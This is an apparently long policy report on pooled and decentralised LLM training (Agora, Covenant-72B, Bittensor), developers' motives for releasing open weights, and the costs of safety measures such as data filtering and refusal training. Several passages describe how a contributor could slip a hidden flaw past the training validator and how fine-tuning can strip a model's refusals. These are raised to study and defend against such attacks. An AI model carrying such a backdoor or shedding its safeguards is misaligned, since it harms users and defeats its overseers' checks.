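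Covenant's contributors each needed enough memory for the whole model, but Pluralis Research's Agora system divides the model into seven consecutive stages and gives each machine only one. A coordinating program sends a piece of text through a machine in each stage in turn, then sends the corrections back along the same route. Machines that hold the same stage average 5% of their weights every 20 steps, which keeps their copies from drifting apart. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that compressing the signals between stages about a hundredfold made this workable over ordinary connections.

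Pluralis asked for a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a download speed of 200 megabits a second, so an owner of a good gaming computer could take part. It barred nearly all data-centre chips, partly to prove that the system could work without them. Between 14 May and 23 June 2026, 330 contributors' machines helped train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters. The run processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as a conventional H100 cluster would have, and its final prediction error was close to that of a reference run on such a cluster.

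| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Who could join | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved contributors | 32.7% |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved contributors | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Anyone with at least eight B200s | 67.1% |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | Anyone with a suitable consumer or workstation card, up to about 60 at a time | Not in the comparison |

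The MMLU scores are from Lidin and colleagues, who tested the version of Consilience from its first training run. Each MMLU question has four possible answers, so Consilience did no better than guessing. Nous Research presented that run as evidence that the method worked at this size. It then turned to making better models, including one it planned to fine-tune from a model by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

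Volunteers asked to join Agora from 612 internet addresses. Pluralis admitted machines at 208 of them, typically after a wait of several hours. It limited the number because each new machine disturbs the others and because too many copies of a stage can diverge.

The company also supplied much of the computing. Only Pluralis could run the first and last stages, which had about 30% of the pooled computing power during a stable stretch of the run. It also kept four machines in each of the five middle stages. If those were as fast as its machines in the first and last stages, Pluralis supplied about 56% of the total. By that estimate, Pluralis-8B narrowly fails to count as a community-funded model, even though hundreds of outside machines helped to train it.

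### Paying contributors in tokens

Covenant-72B counts as community-funded, but its contributors are harder to describe as volunteers. Renting the minimum of eight B200s would cost about $2,700 a day at the Amazon price used earlier. Few hobbyists own that much hardware or could afford to lend it for free.

They may also have needed very fast connections. Lidin and colleagues describe a download limit of 500 megabits a second, a speed some homes have. But downloading twenty updates of 2 gigabytes each at that speed would take more than ten minutes, and they report a pause of 70 seconds. The figures would roughly agree if the limit was really 500 megabytes a second, which is eight times as fast and closer to what a data centre has.

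Contributors were paid through Bittensor, a blockchain with its own currency, TAO. Bittensor has 128 subnets, each of which rewards people for one kind of digital work, and Covenant ran its training on Subnet 3. The people who supply the work are called miners, as in Bitcoin. The *Pretraining whitepaper* from Macrocosmos, a company that builds on the network, points out that Bitcoin's enormous computing power only secures Bitcoin, while Bittensor is supposed to pay for useful computing.

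The network regularly issues new tokens, which Bittensor users call emissions, and divides them among the subnets. On Subnet 3, miners whose updates improved the model most earned the most. An earlier paper, *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025), tested this arrangement on a 1.2-billion-parameter model without controlling who registered or what hardware they used.

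The best miners could earn up to 28 TAO a day, according to Learn Bittensor, a guide to the network. That would be about $9,500 at $338 per TAO, the price just before Covenant left Bittensor. The guide seems to describe an earlier version of the subnet, with H100s and only 15 places per round, so its figure is a poor basis for estimating profits on Covenant-72B. But it suggests that a skilled operator could rent the hardware and still make money.

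"Supplier" is therefore a better word than "volunteer" for most of these contributors, though some may also have cared about the cause. The number of people is also unclear. Lidin and colleagues treat 70 as a minimum because a Bittensor identity can change owners, but registration is open, so one owner could also hold several identities.

Paying miners in tokens moves the cost to other people. Miners who need to cover their bills sell their TAO, so part of the money for Covenant-72B presumably came from whoever bought those tokens. Existing TAO holders also bore some of the cost, since each new token makes theirs a smaller share of the total. Most of these people were probably hoping the price would rise and had no particular reason to ask what the finished model would do.

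*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), from Pluralis, argues that contributors will never recover the cost of a very large model if anyone can take the weights and use them for free. It proposes splitting the model among participants and repeatedly transforming the pieces, so that nobody can collect them over time and fit them together. Contributors could then earn money when others used the model. But this would fund pooled training by giving up the open weights that attract many people to it.

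### Who makes the decisions

Contributors to Covenant-72B had very little say over the model. Covenant chose the training text, most of it from a public collection of web pages, and prepared it for them to download. It wrote the software and extended the training schedule when fewer contributors turned up than it needed. Templar's *Checkpoint One*, notes by the team that ran the subnet, describes how the organisers gave miners less time per round when miners found ways to work faster. Covenant also post-trained the chat version and published the weights under a permissive licence, so anyone looking for the model's provider would start with Covenant.

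The validator rewarded updates that lowered prediction error on the training text, whatever that text taught the model. It did not check whether the updates were safe. Someone who trained a hidden flaw into the model might pass the test if the same update also improved its predictions. Averaging and rescaling would weaken the flaw, but the validator didn't test for it, and none of the benchmarks Lidin and colleagues report tests for dangerous answers.

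Covenant's method also gives it less control over whether the model is released, because every active contributor has a complete, current copy. If Covenant had found near the end of training that the model was too dangerous to publish, it would have had to trust each contributor to delete their copy. A company that trains on its own machines can still withhold the model at that stage.

Agora avoids this problem for outside contributors, who each receive only one stage. Avraham and colleagues go further and say that no single party ever has all the weights. That seems to conflict with how they ran Pluralis-8B, because Pluralis had machines in all seven stages and regularly saved copies of the weights, so it had everything it needed to assemble the model.

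### Covenant's break with Bittensor

On 9 April 2026, weeks after Covenant-72B came out, Covenant announced it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Samuel Dare, accused Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor, of secretly controlling a network that was supposed to have no owner. The two had worked together on the 2025 paper that introduced the validator.

Three people jointly hold the keys needed to approve upgrades to the network. Dare called this "decentralization theatre" and said Steeves effectively controlled all three, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). He also accused Steeves of suspending emissions to Covenant's subnets, removing its power to moderate its own chat channels, shutting down its subnet infrastructure and selling tokens to pressure the company. Dare said the suspension had eliminated the team's income, according to Unchained's *Covenant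 AI Calls Bittensor Decentralization Theatre, Exits Network as TAO Falls 15%*.

Steeves replied the next day that he had no power to suspend emissions, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He had sold some of his holdings in Covenant's three subnets because, he said, they were not running and were destroying nearly all the tokens they would otherwise have paid out. The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily preventing Dare from deleting posts he called honest criticism, and said he didn't know what the complaint about infrastructure referred to. He did not respond to the claim that he controlled the three keyholders.

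Steeves's supporters accused Dare in turn. TAO fell 15% within two hours of the announcement, and *Covenant exits Bittensor*, in the market newsletter Sapho Report, reported that Dare had sold subnet tokens worth about 37,000 TAO (roughly $10 million) as he left. *The Bittensor Schism*, published by TAO Daily, a site that favours Bittensor, asked whether this was a "rug pull", the crypto term for founders cashing out and leaving other investors with the losses. Steeves wrote that Dare had acted "out of malice and greed."

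Steeves and Dare agree on more than their language suggests. Steeves accepts that he sold the tokens and that his sales changed the subnets' emissions, and says anyone's sales would do the same. That means a large enough investor can reduce a project's income without any special powers. Dare's charge that Steeves also controls upgrades is more serious. Steeves hasn't responded to it, but his silence doesn't show whether it is true.

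Bittensor then changed its rules to let subnet owners lock up their tokens for a fixed period as a sign that they mean to stay. TAO Times' *From crisis to conviction* describes this scheme, called Conviction. One critic worried that disgruntled miners could use it to depose an owner. Steeves rebuilt Subnet 3 under the name Teutonic and promised to train a trillion-parameter model, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live*. Covenant said it would continue its work elsewhere.

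The weights of Covenant-72B stayed public throughout, but anyone relying on emissions to fund later work on the model would have had to find the money elsewhere. According to FalconX's *State of Bittensor*, whose author has a financial interest in the network, investors feared that successful start-ups would use Bittensor's emissions to get established and then leave.

### Could anyone stop a pooled run?

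Kryś and colleagues are concerned about training runs that nobody coordinates. In a fully peer-to-peer network, the machines find each other, check each other's work and reorganise when one disappears. A government that wanted to stop the training would have no company to order and no single data centre to close. The same network could later run the model. They write that people who build these systems recognise the problem but have no clear solution.

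They also see reasons to want such networks. Collectively owned models could keep a few companies from gaining too much power. People might also allow training on private data, such as car sensor readings, if the data never had to leave their own machines.

Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training system was fully decentralised, and none of the runs published since then has been either. Covenant could have stopped its run by withdrawing the training text or switching off the validator. Pluralis's gatekeeper program issued short-lived credentials to every machine, so Pluralis could remove any machine by not renewing its credentials. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that their run "was not decentralized" and depended on Pluralis's machines, though they hope to do without a central organiser eventually. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026)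 presents a newer system. In its main shared test, a coordinator averaged the updates from six workers on one machine.

Stopping a run does not undo the training already done, however. Covenant published intermediate versions of its model as well as the final one, so a contributor who disagreed with a shutdown could have continued training alone from the latest published version, given enough hardware.

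The difficulty of getting that hardware is the main obstacle, and it supports the other half of Kryś and colleagues' argument. Training over the internet changes where the chips can be, but it doesn't reduce the number of calculations. Large companies can also adopt any method that works better than their own. Pooling more machines also wastes some of their computing power. Epoch AI reports that going from one group of machines to eight under DiLoCo lowers quality as much as losing a third of the computing power, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 groups would need six times as much computing power as a data centre for the same result.

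In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised training runs had used about a thousandth of the computing used to train the largest models. The amount used in decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. At those rates, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubted that developers of decentralised models could gather enough chips this decade.

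Covenant-72B was already in training at that point and didn't keep up the 20-fold pace. By the usual FLOP formula, it took less than twice as much computing as Consilience had the year before. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 20 times as much as Covenant-72B. Pluralis-8B, which came later, took about a fifteenth as much as Covenant-72B.

Regulators can't ignore pooled training just because its models trail the frontier. A rule that relies on monitoring large data centres would miss it, and Epoch AI expects the gap to narrow as chips and training methods improve. So far, each of the big runs has had a company behind it that officials could contact.

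## Why developers give their models away

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up most of the chance to charge for them. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, reports that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect only about 4% of the money. Developers who publish anyway have other reasons, which affect how much work they will do on safety. A company that gives models away to sell more chips can easily wait a month for extra tests, but a company trying to overtake a rival may feel that it can't.

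### Selling something that goes with the model

Nvidia has the clearest business reason to publish models. Bryan Catanzaro, the vice president who helps lead its Nemotron models, said in Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro* that publishing them "is actually a business decision", not charity. More than 500 technical staff work on Nemotron.

Catanzaro gave two reasons why Nvidia builds open models. The first is that Nvidia has to decide which kinds of calculation its future chips should speed up, and that depends on how developers will design their models. Customers such as Meta can't tell Nvidia everything they learn about model design, because the findings are expensive and they guard them closely, so Nvidia trains large models to find out. The second is that Nvidia sells more chips when more people build with AI. Catanzaro himself started using CUDA, Nvidia's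 programming system, as a graduate student in 2006, after the company's chief scientist visited Berkeley to promote it. Part of his code ran about two hundred times faster. Nvidia hopes open models will win over today's students in the same way.

Nvidia could learn about chip design from models it kept private, so only the second reason requires it to publish anything. Artzi (2026) suggests in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that there is a further benefit, because if many developers train and run models, perhaps none of them will grow strong enough to design its own chips. Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, wrote the essay in his university role.

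Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said in the company's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* that it makes money from its open Qwen models because customers train and run them on its cloud. But customers can run the same weights on anyone's machines, so other cloud companies can sell the service even though Alibaba pays for the training.

### Developers, recruits and rivals

*Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the Llama models gave Meta influence over what other developers built, even while rivals earned more by selling access to closed models. That influence is hard to keep because many developers can compare a new model with the ones they already use. In a 2026 Mozilla survey, 79% of developers used open models, and half used both open and closed ones.

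DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has stressed recruiting as a reason to release models openly. In a 2024 interview that MR Online published in translation, he called open source a matter of culture as well as business, and said, "Giving back is an honor, and it attracts talent." He also thought that DeepSeek lost little by publishing, because keeping a model closed only delays competitors for a short time. He said the company's real advantage was what its team had learned.

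Free models also push down the prices that rivals can charge. DeepSeek's low running costs had already set off a price war among Chinese developers by the time of that interview, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. Companies that build on other people's models welcome the competition. In Forlini's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026), Michele Catasta, president of the coding service Replit, said that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure."

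Artzi asks who pays for this competition. Closed-model companies accuse some open developers of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If the accusation is true, those developers' models rely partly on research that closed-model companies paid for. Artzi notes that the evidence is disputed.

### National policy

Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, thinks China is betting on diffusion, expecting to shape how AI develops if people everywhere build on its models. He thinks Washington is betting on control instead. Artzi also suspects that industrial policy is behind the Chinese labs' openness, but he warns that outsiders can't tell how much the labs depend on state subsidies.

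American companies use the national argument too. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models, after the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, responded by sharing an open letter defending open weights. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories that day, including Microsoft and Palantir, and OpenAI signed later. The letter claimed that open models strengthen safety and American leadership.

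Forlini found a business interest behind almost every signature. Nvidia wants more customers for its chips, Replit wants cheap models, and OpenAI may fear that the government will decide which models companies can offer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, didn't sign. He opposed a ban but thought broad access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. He has a business interest too, since Anthropic sells closed models. Artzi acknowledges that closed-model companies have this interest but still takes their safety arguments seriously. That seems right, because a profit motive is a reason to check a claim, and both sides have one.

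The US government decided against the ban, according to Mozilla. The Department of Energy has since backed open models through its Genesis Open Models Initiative. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Simon Hedlin (2026) wants the government to go much further. Hedlin argues that American developers could spread better safeguards worldwide by building them into popular open models, and that China would more readily agree to rules that bound both countries equally.

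### How Meta closed its models and opened them again

Meta launched Llama in February 2023. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, used to argue that releasing the weights didn't undercut Meta's revenue, because the company didn't sell access to its models. Llama 4 disappointed people in April 2025. That June, Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new AI lab.

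The policy changed soon afterwards. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would bring new risks and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). Meta released the laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without its weights. It used the model in its own apps and offered a private preview to selected partners, which made Muse Spark harder to get than its rivals' paid models (Kahn 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Meta said it withheld the weights for safety reasons (eWeek, *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI*).

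Four months later Zuckerberg published an essay that argued for putting AI in everybody's hands. He told Axios that he worried more about centralised control than about any of the specific risks other people discuss (*Zuckerberg*, 2026). On the same day Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark, under a licence that allows nearly any use. Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. It has 816 billion parameters, uses 42 billion of them for each token, and runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes extra safety training, which Meta added because the weights would be public.

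By then Meta had a better model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports Wang as saying that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Zuckerberg, meanwhile, had suggested on a podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret.

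Safety may explain part of this history. Extra training could have made Meta more comfortable about publishing, and the release of Kimi K3 in July meant that withholding a model of similar strength would have protected people less. But Meta's commercial position had also changed, because giving away Muse Spark cost it less once it had Muse Wonder. Zuckerberg now plans paid versions of Meta's AI, so his old argument about revenue no longer holds for its best model. The licence for Muse Spark Open also limits commercial use, though many developers can use the model for free.

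OpenAI has followed a similar rule, publishing the weights of weaker models while keeping a stronger one closed. In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that he thought the company had been on the wrong side of history about open source. That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first new language models with published weights since GPT-2 in 2019. Two days later, it launched GPT-5, the stronger model, without publishing its weights.

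### What volunteers and nonprofits want

Scientists want models they can inspect. Artzi calls open models a lifeline for academic research, including his own. According to Interconnects, researchers who study how models work inside are among the heaviest users of Ai2's Olmo. A company can withdraw a closed model or change it without notice, which may ruin an experiment halfway through.

To check a claim about training, another team needs the data and code as well as the weights, so that it can repeat the work. EleutherAI trained its Pythia models on the same text in the same order and published tools for reconstructing that sequence, so that a researcher could find out what text each model had been trained on before it gained a particular ability.

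Some groups want to avoid depending on any company. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. The Swiss developers of Apertus also wanted a model that their country could own.

Reputation matters to volunteers too. Artzi points out that people who contribute to open source gain experience and a better CV. OpenAI hired some of EleutherAI's leaders, evidently impressed by their unpaid work there. Reputation also mattered to CoreWeave, which lent the group processors partly in return for public thanks.

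For other developers, open access is a political principle. Nous Research says its mission is to "create and proliferate open access to intelligence." It lists this work under human rights and freedoms, and says powerful AI should belong to "the many rather than the privileged few." Nous is a venture-funded company, so its beliefs and its business are hard to separate. Its website promotes a free two-week trial, on the Nous Portal, of a model by the Chinese company Tencent. This suggests that Nous hopes to earn money from people who use its software, even when another company trained the model.

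Projects built on a blockchain add a financial motive. The miners who trained Covenant-72B earned Bittensor's tokens, and an impressive model could raise the price of those tokens. Token holders therefore had a reason to want the model finished and noticed, even if they never meant to use it.

### What the motives predict about safety

A developer has more reason to pay for safety if harm would cost it money and it can wait. If refusals drive its users away, it has less reason to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. The table shows what we would expect from each motive, leaving aside fines and lawsuits.

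| Motive | Would harm cost the developer money? | Is delay costly? | Would refusals put off its users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling chips or cloud services | Little, unless it led to limits on open models | Little; customers need computers anyway | Somewhat; they want a model they can adapt |
| Winning developers | Some, if business customers took fright | Yes; developers may settle on another model | Yes, if harmless requests fail |
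| Recruiting | Little, unless staff objected | Yes; researchers like to publish first | Hardly |
| Weakening rivals | Little | Yes; the model must be close to the rival's best | Yes; they could stay with the rival |
| National policy | Little; the public bears it | Yes, if the government sees a race | Depends on what the government wants |
| Scientific access and reproducibility | Little; there are few sales to lose | Little | Somewhat; some experiments need a model without them |
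| Independence from companies | Some; the users may be the ones harmed | Little | Depends on the community's own rules |
| Reputation | Indirectly, through jobs and grants | Some | Hardly |
| Belief in unrestricted access | Little | Some; waiting restricts access | Yes; refusals restrict access too |
| Token value | Yes, if the price fell | Yes; token holders want news of progress | Hardly; most never use the model |

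The second column gives developers little reason for caution. When someone misuses a downloaded model, most of the harm falls on the victim. Open developers do share one risk, that a serious incident could lead a government to restrict all of them. In July 2026, talk of a ban threatened Nvidia and Replit because of a model that neither had made. Soon after the letter, its supporters announced the Open Secure AI Alliance to build and share safety tools, as one would expect of companies that could all lose business together. But each would suffer only part of the losses from a ban, so each still has a reason to leave the expensive work to others.

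Covenant-72B fits its row of the table well. Its miners earned tokens for improving the model's predictions, and nobody earned more for making it refuse dangerous requests.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests, noting that the company couldn't take the weights back once they were public. OpenAI earned its money from ChatGPT and from selling access to closed models, so delaying a free model by a few weeks cost it little revenue, while a scandal over that model could have hurt the products it sold.

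Meta fits this explanation less well. Zuckerberg wrote in August 2026 that slowing American releases even by a month could endanger the country's lead. By that reasoning, Meta should have published Muse Spark as fast as it could. It promised the weights within weeks but took a little over two months, and it gave the model additional safety training. It is unclear how much of the delay was due to safety, but Meta did spend money on a safeguard that it knew users might remove. Perhaps it worried about its reputation, since people who will never read a licence still know that Meta owns Facebook and WhatsApp.

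Not everyone who gives time to an open model believes in unrestricted access. BLOOM's volunteers wanted the model to be open, but its licence still prohibits some uses. The Māori speech project restricts its data because the community wants to keep control of it. Of the community motives, only the political one treats limits as wrong in themselves, so not every volunteer project will behave as Nous's mission would suggest.

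The power to stop a release depends more on who controls a developer than on why it publishes its models. Zuckerberg has promised that Meta's independent board will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them, but reviewing a release is a weaker power than blocking it. If he means the board of directors, he could also replace directors who opposed him, because he controls most of the shareholders' votes. When Meta released Muse Spark Open, it said the model met the thresholds in the company's own framework and didn't mention the board.

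A government can also stop a release. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively forced two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market, according to Forlini. It could do this because Anthropic ran the models itself. With an open-weight model, the government would have to act before publication.

A volunteer project may have a chief organiser who can veto a release, as BigScience did, but the veto has little effect if contributors already hold full copies of the model, as they did in Covenant.

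### When the reasons run out

A company that releases its models for business reasons can stop when those reasons change. According to AI Directory's summary of a Financial Times report, Alibaba reorganised in favour of closed models it can sell, after arguments over strategy and the departure of senior members of the Qwen team. Its cloud strategy had once looked like a lasting reason to keep Qwen open, but renting out computers no longer seemed to be enough, and Alibaba wanted to charge for the models too.

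Even Nvidia's commitment has limits. Lambert suggests in Interconnects that Nemotron could become good enough to annoy Nvidia's largest customers, who sell their own models. Nvidia could also do so well that it keeps its best models for itself, or competition in chips could take away the profits that pay for Nemotron. Google, Amazon and Microsoft already make their own AI chips, and Forlini reports that OpenAI and Anthropic want to depend less on Nvidia, partly by building theirs. So far Nvidia has expanded the project.

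Published weights remain usable after a developer changes its policy. People can still use the old Llama models, but Meta's switch to closed models in April 2026 left them without an open successor until August. A developer that has moved on to other models also has less reason to fix faults in one it gave away.

Money troubles affect start-ups as well as volunteers. Hedlin notes that some companies with open models have struggled to raise capital because investors doubt the value of a business that gives its weights away. Well-known volunteer projects that closed for lack of money are harder to find. BigScience had always planned to last a year. EleutherAI lost many volunteers but survived by becoming an institute with paid staff.

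Covenant comes closest, since by its own account it had lost its token income when it left Bittensor.

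## What safety work costs and who has paid for it

Safety work ranges from deleting biology papers from the training text to hiring specialists to find out what a model knows about viruses. Some of it costs a few thousand dollars, and some requires experts who are hard to find. Most of it becomes less effective once other people have the model's weights.

| Work | Main cost | Once others hold the weights |
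|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training text | Computing, and examples labelled by experts | Lasts best, but only for some kinds of knowledge |
| Training the model to refuse | People who write and judge answers | Further training removes it |
| Expert testing for biological and cyber risks | Specialists' time | Describes the model as released, which others can change |
| Testing a deliberately altered model | Computing and specialists' time | Estimates what others could do with the weights |
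| Separate filter models | Computing on every request | Work only if whoever runs the model keeps them |
| Monitoring afterwards | Staff, for as long as people use the model | Covers little beyond the developer's own service |

### An experiment in filtering

Filtering removes text from the training data so that the model never learns the text's contents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. The team came from EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body.

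The team had to find the unwanted text among more than 400 million documents. They started with scientific papers that an earlier project had gathered as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and used a language model to pick out 6,178 technical terms from them. With an ordinary text search, they then kept every document that contained fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the total. The rest could go to a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples to tell risky biology from harmless text. In a stricter version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged.

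The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens. On a test in which the model scored each of four answers separately, the unfiltered model got 36.3% right and the strictly filtered one got 24.4%, about what guessing would give. When the model was given all four answers together, the filter lowered accuracy less, from 43.0% to 35.4%, perhaps because models learn shortcuts for choosing between answers. On four general tests, the average was about 56% with and without the filter.

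Then the team attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of biology text the filter had removed. Earlier safeguards tend to fail within a few hundred steps of such training, but the filtered models still resisted substantially after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Fine-tuning on harmless general text quickly undid the main alternative safeguard but had no effect on the filtered models.

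Even a filtered model could use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. Another safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful topics, helped with this, but no model resisted both kinds of attack combined. Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies. A model trained on no abusive text can still produce some, and other researchers' filtered models weren't consistently harder to turn toxic.

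### What the filter cost

O'Brien and colleagues compared the arithmetic needed for filtering with the arithmetic needed for one training run.

2.62 × 10^20 ÷ 3.14 × 10^22 ≈ 0.83%

About two-thirds of that 0.83% went into preparation, mostly having a large model write and label examples for the classifier. Another group could skip this work by reusing the classifier.

Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 chip-hours, compared with 15,632 chip-hours for a training run.

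2,880 ÷ 15,632 ≈ 18%

The chips must have been idle or running inefficiently for most of the filtering time. At $2 per chip-hour, filtering cost about $5,800 and one training run cost about $31,000.

The share falls for larger models, because the filter processes each document once regardless of the model's size. Apertus 70B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 27 times as many as these models. Filtering that much text at the same speed would take about 79,000 chip-hours and cost about $157,000, or 1.3% of the model's pretraining cost of roughly $12 million. This rough estimate does not account for the difficulty of filtering many languages, since the filter's technical terms came from English-language papers and Apertus covers more than 1,800 languages.

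Developing the filter cost much more than running it, because the team had to pretrain a new model for each version it wanted to compare. All the pretraining ran under a computing contract worth $476,000. O'Brien and colleagues don't say who paid for the contract, but they thank other supporters. CoreWeave donated the chips EleutherAI used to develop the filters, the attacks ran on a British research cluster, and a Cambridge fellowship partly supported one of the two lead researchers. The labelled papers and test questions came from the earlier project, which had spent over $200,000 on them and related material.

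A 2026 follow-up, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, suggests that filtering can be more precise. With medicine as the unwanted subject, removing individual tokens reduced medical knowledge as much as removing whole documents, but did less damage to other knowledge. A filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered one trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering's effect on medical knowledge grew with the size of the training run, which is encouraging because both experiments used small models.

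*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety research, nevertheless calls computing cost the main limitation of this approach. That seems inconsistent with the 0.83% figure, unless the review means the cost of pretraining. A developer that has already trained a model has to retrain it from scratch to filter its data. Casper and colleagues add that a developer may not discover a bad filter until the end of a long run. A project with only one allocation of computing time could then end up publishing a model trained on badly filtered data.

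### Filtering at OpenAI and Moonshot

OpenAI reused its GPT-4o filters on the pretraining text for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the halving in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company hadn't cut this way. The two models did about equally well on biology, and the researchers concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins."

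This is weak evidence against filtering as EleutherAI practised it. A model trained on half the papers on a subject can still learn most of it, and gpt-oss and o4-mini probably differed in other ways too. Casper and colleagues think the details of a filter matter a great deal, and complain that developers often don't publish how much text they removed, which makes the results hard to compare.

In October 2026, Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company noticed that the model got steadily better at breaking into software as post-training went on. It traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both for the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

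The company then gave two versions of the model an in-house test on recently disclosed flaws in real software, with three attempts at each task. The version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor.

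Neither Maier nor Constantin says what this work cost or reports testing how easily fine-tuning would restore the lost skill. Fine-tuning might restore it, because the model had presumably learned a good deal about software flaws in pretraining, before the cuts, and general coding practice uses many of the same abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Breaking into software may be too closely tied to writing it for a filter to separate them.

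Moonshot also gave up some performance. DeepSeek reports that its open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the same tasks. Without the cuts, Moonshot could have claimed the better score, and some customers want a model that is good at finding flaws in their own software.

### Refusals, filter models and monitoring

Training a model to refuse takes little computing. It is one part of post-training, and all of DeepSeek-V3's post-training cost about $10,000 in chip time.

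People's time may cost more. Somebody has to decide which requests the model should refuse, write good answers and judge bad ones. The Polish foundation SpeakLeash collected over 60,000 responses from the public about toxic text. If each took a minute, a company paying $15 an hour would have spent $15,000. Judging answers about pathogens would cost far more per hour, because few people are qualified to do it.

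Refusals are also the safeguard that others can remove most easily. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes research in which safety fine-tuning acted as a "wrapper" that suppresses abilities without deleting them. Wallace and colleagues used some extra training to bring gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests close to zero, with no loss of general ability. Refusal training therefore protects against misuse by the majority of people, who use the model as released.

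A separate filter model, which blocks dangerous requests or answers, adds to the computing cost of every use. The amount depends on the filter's size relative to the main model's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion weights per token, so a filter with 1 billion weights that read every request and answer would add about 2% to the computing, and one with 8 billion would add about 16%. Whoever runs the model pays for this, so a developer can publish a good filter that nobody uses.

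*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) examined Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service with the company's filter on, and on another company's machines with the official weights and no such filter. A customer who switches to a cheaper host may therefore lose a safeguard without knowing it was there.

Monitoring requires staff to look for misuse and respond to it for as long as people use the model. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers could offer limited access first, watch for unexpected uses and publish the weights later. Moonshot had up to twelve days in which it could have done this, because it offered K3.1 Pro through its apps before the weights were due. A volunteer project would have to rent machines and find people to watch the traffic.

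After publication, a developer can search public sites for altered copies and try to trace harmful output back to a model. Casper and colleagues list the need for better tools for this among the unsolved problems. Outsiders can do some of this work because they can see the same public copies.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes three main kinds of test that developers use for dangerous abilities. The cheapest is an automated set of questions. Another is expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. The third is an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model and requires recruiting and supervising two groups.

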